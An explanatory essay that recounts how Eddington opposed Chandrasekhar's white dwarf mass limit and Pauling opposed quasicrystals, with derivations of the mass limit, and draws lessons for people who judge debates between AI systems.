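# Eddington against the white dwarf mass limit and Pauling against quasicrystals: authority, evidence and lessons for judges of AI debates

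## The two disputes and what a judge had to decide

In two twentieth-century disputes, an eminent scientist publicly rejected a less famous colleague's correct result. From 1935 the British astronomer Arthur Eddington denied that white dwarf stars have a maximum mass, which the young Indian astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar had calculated. From 1985 the American chemist Linus Pauling denied the existence of quasicrystals, a kind of solid that the Israeli materials scientist Dan Shechtman had found with an electron microscope. Most onlookers could not redo the calculation or interpret the microscope images, but they still had to decide whom to believe. A person judging a debate between two AI systems is in much the same position.

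Chandrasekhar worked out the core of his result on the white dwarf mass limit at 19, on the ship that took him from India to England in 1930. He was 24 when he presented the full version to the Royal Astronomical Society in London on 11 January 1935. Eddington, then 52, spoke directly after him and said that relativistic degeneracy, the behaviour of tightly squeezed electrons on which the whole result depended, did not exist. Bonolis (2017), in *Stellar structure and compact objects before 1940*, calls Eddington the most influential astrophysicist of his time. He had held the Plumian Chair of Astronomy at Cambridge since 1913 (*Eddington RSE Obituary*, on MacTutor, the University of St Andrews history of mathematics website) and had been President of the Royal Astronomical Society from 1921 to 1923 (another obituary on MacTutor). He repeated the attack in Paris later in 1935 and at Harvard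 in 1936, and he had not withdrawn it when he died in 1944. Chandrasekhar completed his theory of white dwarfs in 1939, moved on to other problems, and shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1983.

Shechtman was 41 when he saw his first quasicrystal on 8 April 1982, in a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese, while working at what is now the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Crystals of golden proportions* (2011), the head of the laboratory gave him a crystallography textbook and suggested he read it, and his boss (as Shechtman later recalled) asked him to leave the research group. A journal rejected his paper in the summer of 1984, but *Physical Review Letters* published a paper on the discovery that November, which he wrote with three co-authors, including the well-known physicist John Cahn. Pauling joined the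 dispute only in 1985, when he was 84 and had a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, a Nobel Peace Prize and a long career in crystal structure. He kept publishing arguments against quasicrystals until he died in 1994. Shechtman received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011.

So the two challengers differed somewhat in standing. Chandrasekhar was a beginner facing the leader of his field, whereas Shechtman in 1985 was an established researcher of 44 with respected people on his side. Pauling's published opposition lasted nine years, not the decades often claimed, and Eddington's lasted nearly ten. The rough treatment Shechtman received from 1982 to 1984 came from people other than Pauling.

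Astronomers supposedly took decades to accept the white dwarf mass limit. The summary above Wali (1982), *Chandrasekhar vs. Eddington*, blames ridicule by a preeminent astronomer for the delay. *Asteroseismology across the HR diagram* (2022) also blames Eddington's stature, and finds overtones of age, authority, race and nationality in the quarrel. These accounts make two claims, that astronomers held back and that they did so because of who Eddington was. Chandrasekhar's humiliation one afternoon is not enough to establish either. The magazine *The Observatory* printed a more or less verbatim account of that afternoon, as the astronomer Virginia Trimble points out in *Chandrasekhar and the history of astronomy*, but the listeners' motives are much harder to determine.

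### White dwarfs and the pressure of cold electrons

A white dwarf is the dense remnant of a star that has stopped burning nuclear fuel. According to Bonolis, astronomers knew by 1910 that Sirius B, the faint companion of the brightest star in the night sky, had 0.96 of the Sun's mass but gave out about 400 times less light than the Sun. A cool red star could be that faint, but in 1915 the American astronomer Walter Adams obtained the spectrum of Sirius B and found that it was white, and therefore hot. A hot surface gives out a lot of light per square metre, so to be that faint Sirius B had to be small, roughly the size of the Earth. The Sun's mass in the Earth's volume gives a density of nearly two tonnes per cubic centimetre.

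In an ordinary star, hot gas pushes outward and balances gravity. A star without fuel eventually cools and loses that support. In 1926 the Cambridge physicist Ralph Fowler used the new quantum theory to explain what supports a white dwarf instead. No two electrons can occupy the same quantum state, so they fill the states from the lowest energy up, like cars filling a multi-storey car park from the bottom with one car to a bay. Squeezing the gas is like removing bays from every floor, which forces cars to higher floors. Moving electrons to higher states takes energy, so the gas resists being squeezed. This resistance is called degeneracy pressure, and because it doesn't depend on temperature, the electrons would exert it even at absolute zero.

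Chandrasekhar asked what happens in heavier stars, where gravity squeezes harder and the electrons move faster. Electrons cannot move faster than light. *Compact objects for everyone* explains that as they approach that speed, they become less able to hold up the star. This effect, called relativistic degeneracy, leads to a mass limit of about 1.4 times the Sun's mass, above which no white dwarf can support itself. A heavier star that kept its mass would have to go on shrinking. Eddington understood this consequence and thought it absurd. He held that the older, stiffer relation between pressure and density applied at any density, so that every star could become a stable white dwarf.

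Someone in the hall in January 1935 had to choose between two formulas for the pressure of a kind of matter that nobody could make in a laboratory.

### Crystals, diffraction patterns and twins

In a periodic crystal, a small block of atoms called the unit cell repeats at regular intervals in every direction. This repetition limits the symmetries the crystal can have. It can look unchanged after a third, a quarter or a sixth of a turn, but never after a fifth or a tenth, much as triangular, square or six-sided tiles can cover a floor but regular pentagons always leave gaps. This was textbook material in 1982, and its simple proof is still correct. The mistake was to assume that every ordered solid must be periodic.

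Crystallographers in 1982 could not see the atoms in a solid and count them directly, so they sent X-rays, electrons or neutrons through it and recorded where they came out. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences compares this to shining light through a perforated metal plate. Light waves from the holes overlap, and bright dots appear on a screen where their crests coincide. Atoms take the place of the holes in a solid, and the dots they produce are called a diffraction pattern. Sharp dots mean that the atoms are ordered over long distances, and the symmetry of the dots reflects the symmetry of the arrangement. Shechtman's pattern had sharp dots in concentric rings of ten, and it looked the same after a tenth of a turn. Four or six dots to a ring would have been unsurprising, but Shechtman saw ten and wrote "10 Fold???" in his notebook.

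Crystallographers had a standard explanation for patterns with a forbidden symmetry. Several periodic crystals can grow together at fixed angles, which is called twinning, and each adds its own dots to the picture. If you lay one sheet of squared paper over another, turned by 45 degrees, the lines run in eight directions, although each sheet alone has only four. Twins can imitate a forbidden symmetry in the same way. Shechtman knew this, looked for twins on the first day and found no sign of them. Many who heard of the discovery still attributed the pattern to twins. After the 1984 paper, crystallographers around the world went back to old patterns of the same sort that they had themselves dismissed as twins. Pauling's proposal was a far more elaborate version of the twinning explanation.

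The alternative came from mathematics. In the mid-1970s Roger Penrose found two rhombus-shaped tiles, one fat and one thin, that cover a floor in a pattern that never repeats. The crystallographer Alan Mackay put circles at the corners of such a tiling to stand for atoms, used it as a diffraction grating, and got rings of ten dots. The physicists Paul Steinhardt and Dov Levine connected this with Shechtman's picture, and on Christmas Eve 1984 they published the idea of the quasicrystal, a solid whose atoms follow a strict rule over long distances without repeating periodically. In 1992 the International Union of Crystallography dropped repetition from its definition of a crystal and required only an "essentially discrete diffraction diagram".

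An outsider in 1985 thus had a photograph that both sides accepted as genuine and two explanations of what had produced it. Anyone could count ten dots, but to decide whether they came from one strange crystal or a cluster of ordinary ones, someone had to measure exactly where the dots fell and how small a piece of the metal produced them.

### AI debate

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a game in which two systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which system said the most useful true things. One side's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. They compare the judge to an amateur watching two professionals play Go, who can't evaluate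 the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player. Their central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a true answer is easier to defend than a false one, and a weak judge can follow an argument down to a point small enough to check. They call this an empirical matter, and researchers are still testing it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on questions about lesser-known scientific and technological developments and reported the main result in their title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

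### Content and credibility cues

A judge can attend to the content of an argument or to the arguer. The content in these disputes included the result that the pressure of squeezed electrons grows more slowly as they near the speed of light, and the ring of ten dots in a quasicrystal's diffraction pattern. Eddington's chair and Pauling's prizes were credibility cues, which are signs of trustworthiness separate from the argument. Confidence, wit and citing a famous name are also credibility cues. Two copies of one AI model have no professorships or prizes, but either can sound certain, be funny or quote an authority.

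The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the standard account of the novice who faces two rival experts. Much of what experts say is *esoteric*, meaning that the novice can't tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. Often the novice also can't tell whether the evidence, if true, supports the conclusion. Other statements are *exoteric*, meaning that anyone can assess them. A novice who can follow the premises and the inference has a direct justification for believing the conclusion. Otherwise the justification is indirect, and the novice infers which expert probably knows more from how they perform or what others think of them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, describes the same two kinds of justification and agrees that trying to settle the issue oneself is extremely unpromising when the experts' training gives them such an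 advantage.

People therefore fall back on cues when they can't assess the content, as a small experiment suggests. In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed 54 mock jurors a videotaped trial about whether industrial chemicals called PCBs could have made a plaintiff ill, and varied both the expert's credentials and the difficulty of the testimony. Strong credentials made the witness more persuasive only when the testimony was highly complex. With simpler testimony, the jurors relied mainly on what the witness said. The result is only suggestive, because just thirteen or fourteen people saw each of the four versions of the trial.

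A novice can reasonably use cues to judge experts, and Goldman lists five: the arguments themselves, agreement from other experts, appraisals and credentials, signs of interest or bias, and past record. He thinks past record may be the best of them, but here it strongly favors Eddington and Pauling, who were both wrong. Eddington understood stars better than almost anyone alive, and Pauling had solved crystal structures. Agreement from other experts can also mislead, because Goldman shows that followers who would side with a leader whether the leader was right or wrong add no evidence, however many there are. If astronomers sided with Eddington because of his reputation, their agreement was no more evidence than his opinion alone.

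There is some middle ground between checking the formula and trusting the professorship. A novice can notice whether one expert keeps answering the other's points while the other never replies to his. Goldman accepts this as a fair, though inconclusive, sign of superior knowledge, but warns against confusing it with smoothness, which skilled debaters and coached witnesses can fake. Some claims also become easier to check with time. It takes a specialist to predict whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anybody in the street there will be able to see on the day. In a related result, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate helped AI judges only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge tried to verify what the critic said instead of summarising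 it as testimony.

In both disputes, the famous man also had the more comfortable conclusion, which makes the effect of his authority harder to judge. MacTutor's *The Chandrasekhar-Eddington dispute* credits Eddington's success at the time to his fame and charisma, but also to a conclusion that many found more intuitively satisfying, and it notes that no direct observation then contradicted him. Pauling's view agreed with the textbooks. Irving and colleagues worry about this problem in human judges, who tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. A listener who agreed with Eddington may have deferred to him or may simply have thought that stars don't shrink without end, and an outside observer can't tell which.

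The same two questions apply to both disputes: what could a non-expert have checked at the time, and what did people rely on instead? In 1935, a non-expert might have checked the steps of a calculation and whether Eddington's reply addressed them. From 1985, the possible checks included new specimens, new diffraction patterns, and whether Pauling's proposed crystals would produce dots in the right places.

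## The calculation of the mass limit and Eddington's objection to it

The mass limit comes from comparing the pressure that cold electrons exert at a given density with the pressure that a star of a given mass needs at that density to hold itself up. A rough version of the comparison takes only school algebra. Eddington disputed the physics behind the formula for the electrons' pressure but, as MacTutor notes, not Chandrasekhar's mathematics.

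### Slow and fast electrons

Quantum theory divides the possible combinations of position and momentum into cells of size $h^3$, where $h$ is Planck's constant. At most two electrons, with opposite spins, can share a cell. In a cold gas the electrons fill the cells of lowest momentum first, up to some top momentum $p_0$. Counting the filled cells gives the number of electrons in each unit of volume:

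$$n = \frac{8\pi}{3}\,\frac{p_0^3}{h^3}$$

So if you squeeze the gas into an eighth of its volume, the top momentum doubles.

Pressure is the rate at which particles carry momentum across a surface, divided by the area. For a gas, it equals $n$ times the average product of momentum and speed, divided by three. A slow electron's speed is its momentum divided by its mass, so momentum times speed grows as $p_0^2$, or $n^{2/3}$. Multiplying by $n$ gives a pressure that grows as $n^{5/3}$. Electrons close to the speed of light gain hardly any speed as their momentum increases, so momentum times speed grows only as $p_0$, or $n^{1/3}$, and the pressure grows as $n^{4/3}$.

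The mass of nuclei per electron is fixed, so the same powers hold for the mass density $\rho$. The pressure is $K_1\rho^{5/3}$ for slow electrons and $K_2\rho^{4/3}$ for fast ones, where $K_1$ and $K_2$ are constants. In *The Discovery of the Chandrasekhar Mass and the Chandrasekhar–Eddington Controversy*, the astrophysicist Shaviv (2013) points out that the whole quarrel was about this difference of one third in the exponent.

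As the density rises, the exact pressure shifts smoothly from the first rule to the second. The Leeds physicist Edmund Stoner tabulated it over the whole range in *The Minimum Pressure of a Degenerate Electron Gas* (1932). For typical white dwarf material, the changeover comes at about two tonnes per cubic centimetre, close to the density of Sirius B. At the changeover density, the fastest electrons move at 71 per cent of the speed of light, and the exact pressure is 77 per cent of what the slow-electron rule gives. At a thousand times that density, it is only 12 per cent of what that rule gives. The exact pressure is lower than either simple rule gives at every density.

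### Why fast electrons can balance only one mass

Take a star of mass $M$ and radius $R$. Its two halves attract each other with a force of roughly $GM^2/R^2$, where $G$ is the gravitational constant, and the force acts over an area of roughly $R^2$. The centre therefore needs a pressure of about $GM^2/R^4$. Since the density is about $M/R^3$, we can eliminate the radius:

$$P_{\text{needed}} \approx G M^{2/3} \rho^{4/3}$$

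If the star shrinks until its density doubles, the pressure needed to support it rises by a factor of $2^{4/3}$, about 2.5, while the pressure of slow electrons rises by $2^{5/3}$, about 3.2. A star with too little pressure can thus shrink until its electrons support it, whatever its mass. The two pressures balance at a density proportional to $M^2$, so a heavier white dwarf is smaller as well as denser. After Fowler's paper of 1926, every star seemed able to end as a white dwarf.

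With fast electrons, doubling the density also raises the available pressure by a factor of 2.5, so shrinking doesn't bring the star closer to balance. When we set $K_2\rho^{4/3}$ equal to $GM^{2/3}\rho^{4/3}$, the density cancels and leaves a single mass, $M \approx (K_2/G)^{3/2}$. A lighter star has more pressure than it needs, so it expands until its electrons slow down, and it settles at a definite size. A heavier star has too little pressure at every density, even under the fast-electron rule. The exact pressure is always lower than that rule gives, so the single mass is a maximum.

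### From the rough argument to 1.43 Suns

The rough argument leaves out a numerical factor. Stoner found one in 1930 by pretending that the star has the same density throughout and comparing energies instead of pressures. A star of mass $M$ contains $N = M/(\mu_e m_H)$ electrons, where $m_H$ is the mass of a hydrogen atom and $\mu_e$ is the mass of material per electron, counted in hydrogen atoms. Fast electrons have an average energy of $\tfrac{3}{4}p_0c$, where $c$ is the speed of light. Writing $\hbar$ for $h/2\pi$, the electrons' total energy and the gravitational energy of the sphere are

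$$E_{\text{electrons}} = \frac{3}{4}\left(\frac{9\pi}{4}\right)^{1/3}\frac{\hbar c\,N^{4/3}}{R}, \qquad E_{\text{gravity}} = -\frac{3}{5}\frac{GM^2}{R}$$

Both vary as $1/R$, so they keep the same ratio however far the star shrinks, and they cancel at one mass only. Solving for it gives

$$M_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{15\sqrt{5\pi}}{16}\left(\frac{\hbar c}{G}\right)^{3/2}\frac{1}{(\mu_e m_H)^2}$$

The number in front is about 3.72.

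A real star is much denser at its centre than near its surface. Chandrasekhar therefore required the pressure to balance gravity in every layer: between one layer and the next, it must fall by just enough to carry the weight of the material in between. Chavanis, in *White dwarf stars in D dimensions*, sets out the derivation in full. With the fast-electron rule, the condition becomes a differential equation that the physicist Robert Emden had already studied in a book on spheres of gas in 1907. The equation has no neat solution, but solving it numerically gives the number 2.018, and the limit is

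$$M = \frac{2.018\sqrt{3\pi}}{2}\left(\frac{\hbar c}{G}\right)^{3/2}\frac{1}{(\mu_e m_H)^2}$$

The mass of the electron has cancelled out of the formula, and the number in front is now about 3.10. The quantity $(\hbar c/G)^{3/2}$ is $1.031\times10^{-23}$ kg³, and $m_H$ is $1.674\times10^{-27}$ kg. For $\mu_e = 2$ the formula gives $2.85\times10^{30}$ kg, or 1.43 times the mass of the Sun. Many accounts give 1.44 because they use slightly different values of the constants. For $\mu_e = 2.5$ the formula gives $1.82\times10^{30}$ kg, or 0.92 solar masses, close to the 0.91 that Chandrasekhar first published.

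$\mu_e$ depends on the star's composition. It is 1 for hydrogen, 2 for helium, carbon and oxygen, and 2.53 for lead. Stoner and Chandrasekhar both used 2.5 at first. According to Bonolis, astronomers lowered the figure after Henry Norris Russell and Bengt Strömgren found evidence that stars contain a great deal of hydrogen. A white dwarf has already burned most of its hydrogen, which leaves $\mu_e$ near 2. Correcting the assumed composition raised the limit by more than half, from 0.92 to 1.43, without changing the physics that Eddington disputed.

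### Who found the limit

Fowler's 1926 paper had solved a puzzle that Eddington raised. Under the older physics, a white dwarf would have to expand to cool, but it had no energy left to do so. Degeneracy pressure removed this problem. However, Fowler used the rule for slow electrons, which gives no mass limit. Two years later the Soviet physicist Yakov Frenkel noticed that electrons in very dense stars would become relativistic. He estimated a maximum mass somewhat greater than the Sun's, but Bonolis says nobody took any notice.

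In 1929 Wilhelm Anderson, at Tartu in Estonia, criticised an early paper by Stoner for ignoring relativity in stars as heavy as the Sun. Anderson tried to include it and got a maximum mass of $1.37\times10^{33}$ grams, or 0.69 solar masses, but his relativistic formula was wrong. Stoner corrected the formula and in 1930 published a limit of $2.19\times10^{33}$ grams, or 1.10 solar masses, using $\mu_e = 2.5$. Some histories credit him with 1.7 solar masses, which is the same result converted to $\mu_e = 2$.

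*Anderson and Stoner Published White Dwarf Mass Limits before Chandrasekhar* (Blackman, 2011) emphasises that Stoner's paper appeared in May 1930, before Chandrasekhar's voyage to England. Chandrasekhar did not know of the paper during the voyage, but he cited it when he published his own limit in 1931 and remarked on how closely the two values agreed. He improved on Stoner's calculation by modelling a realistic star, whose density rises towards the centre. This lowered the limit by about a sixth.

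How much credit Chandrasekhar deserves is partly a matter of taste. In a letter to Physics Today, *Placing Chandra's work in historical context*, his biographer Wali quotes the physicist Werner Israel, who thought it fortuitous that Anderson's and Stoner's crude models came so close, and who credited Chandrasekhar with the definitive value. "Fortuitous" seems fair to Anderson, whose formula was wrong. It is less fair to Stoner, whose formula has the same constants to the same powers as the exact one and differs only in the number in front. The physicist Nauenberg says that Stoner had shown that the mass rises steadily with density towards the limit, whereas Chandrasekhar's first paper called the limit a maximum without a valid proof, and that he needed several more months to find one.

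In his full theory of 1935, Chandrasekhar used the exact pressure in every layer of the star, as the Soviet astronomer Viktor Ambartsumian had suggested. He had earlier assumed that matter reaches a maximum density, which kept the star's radius from shrinking to zero. He now dropped that assumption and calculated the whole sequence of white dwarfs numerically. As the central density increases, the mass approaches the limit and the radius falls towards zero.

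The Soviet physicist Lev Landau independently reached a limit of about 1.5 solar masses in a paper that he dated February 1931 and published a year later. He rejected the implication that heavier stars must collapse to a point. Such stars plainly exist without collapsing, he reasoned, so the laws of quantum mechanics must break down somewhere inside them.

Eddington knew Stoner's work well. Nauenberg reports that he encouraged Stoner to pursue what the relativistic formula meant for the structure of stars, and communicated his last two papers on the subject to the *Monthly Notices of the Royal Astronomical Society*, which meant submitting them on Stoner's behalf. According to Shaviv, Stoner thanked Eddington for suggesting the problem of the upper limits. The 1932 paper with the pressure table has "Communicated by Sir A. S. Eddington" under its title, and it contains the formula that Eddington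 declared unsound three years later. Eddington had therefore met the idea before January 1935, though he may not have agreed with it when he communicated the paper, or may have changed his mind later. Neither Nauenberg nor Shaviv can explain why he attacked it only when it came from Chandrasekhar. One difference is that Stoner had left open what happens to a star above the mass limit.

### Eddington's technical objection

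Eddington wrote in 1935 that the foundation of Chandrasekhar's formula "does not inspire confidence". In the passage Ruffini quotes in *On the Critical Mass*, Eddington complained that the formula combined relativistic mechanics with non-relativistic quantum theory. The rule of two electrons to a cell came from a quantum theory built for slow particles, and the relation between momentum and speed came from special relativity. Each theory was sound where it had been tested, but that did not guarantee that they would work together.

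This worry was reasonable. Physicists had already found that they could not make quantum theory relativistic just by inserting Einstein's formula for energy. The first equation they got this way gave the wrong details for the spectrum of hydrogen, and in 1928 Paul Dirac had to find a new equation for the electron. Dirac's equation described a single electron, but a white dwarf has about $10^{57}$ electrons.

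Eddington also made a more specific objection. In quantum theory, a free electron moving in one direction behaves like a travelling wave, while an electron in an enclosure behaves more like a standing wave, such as the vibration of a guitar string. Special relativity describes how a travelling wave looks to observers moving at different speeds, but the walls of an enclosure are at rest for only one of those observers. Eddington argued that formulas for travelling waves might therefore fail for electrons in an enclosure. If so, the usual count of states could be wrong, and the pressure might even depend on the shape of the container.

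All this was good reason to check the formula, but Eddington claimed much more. In a report for the International Astronomical Union, *35 Commission de la constitution des étoiles*, he wrote that the relativistic formula was unsound and that relativity implied the "ordinary" one, with the exponent 5/3. In the commission's next report he called the relativistic formula "altogether fallacious". But a gap in the derivation of one formula does not establish the other. If the cell counting failed for fast electrons, nobody would know their pressure, and Eddington would still have to show that the slow-electron formula applied to them despite the failure of slow-electron mechanics at those speeds.

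Eddington (1939) developed the argument further in *Lorentz-invariance in quantum theory*. He started from the fact that relativity's rules for changing from one observer to another apply to a particle's three space coordinates and its time taken together. Physicists usually measure an electron's position relative to something else, such as a nucleus, and then attach an ordinary time to it. Eddington said that the rules do not apply to this mixture, and that physicists had misused them in calculating the energy of degenerate matter and in Dirac's theory of the hydrogen atom. The hydrogen example weakens his case, because Dirac's theory agreed very well with the measured spectrum. An argument that rules out a successful theory of hydrogen along with the white dwarf limit probably has a mistake in it.

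### The argument from absurdity

Eddington also had an argument that did not depend on waves or enclosures. In the 1935 paper that Shaviv quotes, he reasoned that, under Chandrasekhar's formula, a heavy star that has used up its fuel must go on radiating and contracting until it is a few kilometres across, when its gravity becomes strong enough to stop light from escaping. He called this "almost a reductio ad absurdum" of the formula, and at the January meeting he said that there should be a law of nature against such a collapse.

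The first half of Eddington's argument is excellent physics. He described what astronomers now call a black hole, and did so more clearly than Chandrasekhar, who was avoiding the question. The second half assumes that such an object is impossible, and Eddington had no evidence for that. A strange consequence is a good reason to recheck a calculation, but it doesn't show whether any step is wrong, or which one.

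The argument settles little, because a listener who disliked endless collapse had at least three ways to avoid it, and only one required Eddington to be right about the pressure. Landau found the same consequence ridiculous, but he kept the formula for the pressure and gave up quantum mechanics in the interiors of heavy stars. Chandrasekhar suggested in 1935 that a heavy star might throw off matter until it fell below the limit. If he was right, every star could still end as a white dwarf and the formula could stand.

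### The published replies

Chandrasekhar and the Danish physicist Christian Møller answered within months. Eddington had let them see his manuscript, so their reply appeared in the same issue of the *Monthly Notices*. They wrote that they were "quite unable to follow" his arguments. As MacTutor describes, they used Eddington's own methods to derive the formula he was attacking. They also worked from Dirac's equation, a relativistic quantum theory, which answered the complaint that the formula mixed two incompatible theories. Dirac's equation gives an electron the same relation between energy and momentum that Stoner and Chandrasekhar had used, so the pressure is the same.

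Eddington's next paper turned to the exclusion principle, the one-electron-per-state rule behind degeneracy pressure. He agreed that experiments had confirmed it for electrons in atoms. For large assemblies, he said, some general form of it must exist, but Møller and Chandrasekhar's form conflicted with the uncertainty principle, which limits how exactly an electron can have both a position and a momentum. This objection is hard to accept, because the calculation respects that limit by using cells of size $h^3$. Physicists had also already applied the exclusion principle to large assemblies on Earth. In the late 1920s Wolfgang Pauli and Arnold Sommerfeld treated the loose electrons in a piece of metal as a degenerate gas, which explained the metal's weak magnetism and puzzling heat capacity. Those electrons are too slow to test the relativistic part of the calculation, but they did test the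 part Eddington was now objecting to. Fowler's theory, which he accepted, also relied on that part.

In 1936 Rudolf Peierls, a physicist whom Chandrasekhar had asked for help, proved that the pressure of a relativistic degenerate gas at a given density does not depend on the shape of its container. Shaviv says that Peierls considered the point so simple that it hardly needed a paper. The walls can noticeably disturb the electron waves only within a few wavelengths of the surface. In a white dwarf, the waves of the fastest electrons are about two trillionths of a metre long, so billions of billions of them would fit across the star. Peierls's proof removed the doubt about the container, but it did not address whether quantum theory holds in stars at all.

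The last reply came from three leading theorists. In *On Lorentz invariance in the quantum theory*, Dirac, Peierls and Pryce (1942) answered Eddington's 1939 paper and called his objection mainly a misunderstanding. One of their examples is the hydrogen atom, where physicists treat the central proton as if it sat still in a known place. Eddington objected that if the atom's total momentum is exactly zero, the uncertainty principle makes the proton's position completely uncertain. But the momentum only has to be small enough for the proton to move very slowly, and because a proton is so heavy, its momentum can still be uncertain enough to allow it a fairly definite position.

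Dirac and his colleagues wrote that Eddington's system of mechanics differed from quantum mechanics in many important respects, and that he sometimes used ideas from his own system to accuse quantum mechanics of inconsistency. They showed that physicists' ordinary practice was consistent, but said it was a separate question which of the two systems described nature better.

Eddington had made a better point in 1940, in his last paper on white dwarf matter. He complained that physicists take a formula tested under some conditions and extend it to others, which he called "blind extrapolation". Nobody in 1940 could test matter at two tonnes per cubic centimetre, so it was certainly extrapolation. But it was not quite blind, since physicists had tested the exclusion principle in metals and the mechanics of fast electrons in the laboratory. They had not tested the two together at enormous density.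 Eddington's preferred formula was also an extrapolation, since it applied a rule for slow electrons to fast ones.

### Worries that had merit

Chandrasekhar left the attraction between electrons and nuclei, and the repulsion between electrons, out of his calculation. Rotondo, Rueda and colleagues (2010), in *The relativistic Feynman-Metropolis-Teller theory for white dwarfs in general relativity*, think this unjustified simplification helps to explain why Eddington lacked confidence in the theory. Shaviv agrees that Eddington questioned, among other things, whether electrons move freely through the whole star, although Fowler had also assumed that they do and Eddington did not quarrel with him.

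We can work out how much it matters. In the simplest correction, each nucleus sits at the centre of its own small sphere of evenly spread electrons. The attraction wins over the repulsion, so the electrons bind the material together slightly, and the pressure falls. For fast electrons it falls by a fraction

$$\frac{\Delta P}{P} \approx 0.0046\,Z^{2/3}$$

where $Z$ is the number of protons in the nucleus. The density doesn't appear, because the electrical energy and the energy of fast electrons grow at the same rate as the material is squeezed. For carbon, with six protons, the pressure drops by 1.5 per cent and the mass limit by about 2 per cent, from 1.43 to 1.40 Suns. For iron, with 26 protons, the limit drops by about 6 per cent. A further correction, for the way electrons bunch around the nuclei, changes the pressure by little more than a tenth of one per cent even in iron. Electrical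 forces matter more in light white dwarfs, where Ruffini finds differences from Chandrasekhar's models of up to 30 per cent, but those stars are far from the limit.

At very high density, nuclei also begin to absorb electrons, which turns some of their protons into neutrons and removes particles that were supplying the pressure. In Chandrasekhar's theory, the star reaches the limit only when its central density is infinite. Ruffini explains that when physicists allowed for the absorption of electrons, they found that a white dwarf becomes unstable at a finite density. Its mass is by then close to the limit, so the maximum comes down only a little further.

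Both of these effects reduce the pressure. Eddington's view required more pressure at high density, enough to restore the 5/3 rule and hold up a star of any mass. Correcting the real faults in Chandrasekhar's calculation slightly lowers the maximum mass, which moves the result further from Eddington's position.

### What a physicist could have checked in 1935

Physicists counted the cells in the same way as in the theory of metals, which they had been using for eight years. To get the pressure, they put the relativistic speed of an electron into a standard integral. Stoner had published the integral and its values in 1932, in the journal that most British astronomers read, and anyone could recalculate a few entries in an afternoon. Recalculation confirms, for example, that the slow-electron rule gives a pressure 30 per cent too high at the changeover density.

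The comparison with gravity was even easier. A physicist who distrusted Chandrasekhar's numerical work could use Stoner's uniform star instead and get a limit about 20 per cent too high with only algebra. The precise value was open to argument, but some limit had to exist once the exponent dropped from 5/3 to 4/3. A careful reader of Landau's separate published calculation could also have noticed that he got the same formula despite disliking the conclusion as much as Eddington did.

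A simple version of Eddington's point about waves in an enclosure, with the electrons in a cubic box, can be checked on a page. The University of Manchester's *The equation of state of a relativistic, degenerate Fermi gas*, a modern teaching note, counts the electrons as standing waves. A standing wave must fit a whole number of half wavelengths between opposite walls, whereas the usual travelling-wave count requires whole wavelengths. The allowed standing waves are therefore twice as closely spaced in each of the three directions, which makes eight times as many. But reversing the direction of a standing wave gives the same wave, so across three directions the count includes each wave eight times. Dividing by eight gives the same number of states as the travelling-wave count, and so the same pressure.

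The count in a box leaves out electron spin and the finer points of Dirac's equation. A reader would have needed Møller and Chandrasekhar's paper for those. Some physicists were satisfied by then. Léon Rosenfeld, a theorist at Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen, published a note in *Nature* with Chandrasekhar that year, *Production of electron pairs and the theory of stellar structure*. In it, Chandrasekhar and Rosenfeld (1935) took the limits on stars as already shown and went on to another problem.

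Eddington's derivation of the 5/3 rule was much harder to check, because it relied on a system of physics that he was still inventing and that hardly anyone else used. A physicist with pencil and paper also could not find out whether real matter at two tonnes per cubic centimetre obeyed the formula, or what happened to a star too heavy to be a white dwarf.

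## Minutes, letters and memories of the white dwarf dispute

Writers have retold the quarrel between Eddington and Chandrasekhar so often that readers can easily lose track of when each detail first appeared. Some details come from a magazine's report of the London meeting, the text of a lecture and private letters, all from 1935 and 1936. Others, including most of the hurtful ones, come from interviews Chandrasekhar gave some forty years later, when he was known to have been right.

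Weart (1977), in *S. Chandrasekhar*, recorded some of these memories for the American Institute of Physics. The institute warns readers of its transcripts that memories change with later experiences and feelings, and that interviewees usually edit the text. An answer can also mix fact and guesswork. Chandrasekhar told Weart that he won two major astronomy medals at 42 and that neither citation mentioned white dwarfs. Readers can check the citations, but Chandrasekhar was guessing when he said that the two societies found the subject too controversial.

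### London, 11 January 1935

In *Empire of the Stars*, a review of the historian of science Arthur Miller's book of the same name, Wali (2006) writes that Eddington had followed Chandrasekhar's work closely in the months before the meeting and had given no warning that he disagreed with it. According to Sensenbaugh, in *Chandrasekhar Calculates the Upper Limit of a White Dwarf Star's Mass*, Chandrasekhar saw the programme beforehand, so he knew that Eddington would follow him with a paper called "Relativistic Degeneracy", but not what was in it.

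Chandrasekhar had some reason to expect Eddington's support. According to MacTutor, Eddington had been arguing for years with the Oxford astrophysicist Edward Arthur Milne about the insides of stars. Milne thought that every star has a core of degenerate matter, while Eddington treated the whole star as an ordinary gas. Chandrasekhar's calculation implied that a star above the mass limit stays an ordinary gas throughout, which supported Eddington's view. But it also implied that such a star never becomes a white dwarf.

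*The Observatory* printed what the speakers said. Milne was the first to respond to Chandrasekhar that afternoon, before Eddington presented his paper. He was a rival who had seen Chandrasekhar's paper and had been working on the same problem, but his own paper was late. He partly confirmed Chandrasekhar's results, but he also wanted some of the credit. He said that his methods and results were in many ways the same as Chandrasekhar's, and that both of them found that a heavier star is smaller once it has completely collapsed. He added that his own method, though cruder, gave more insight into the physics and allowed for how little anyone knew about degenerate matter.

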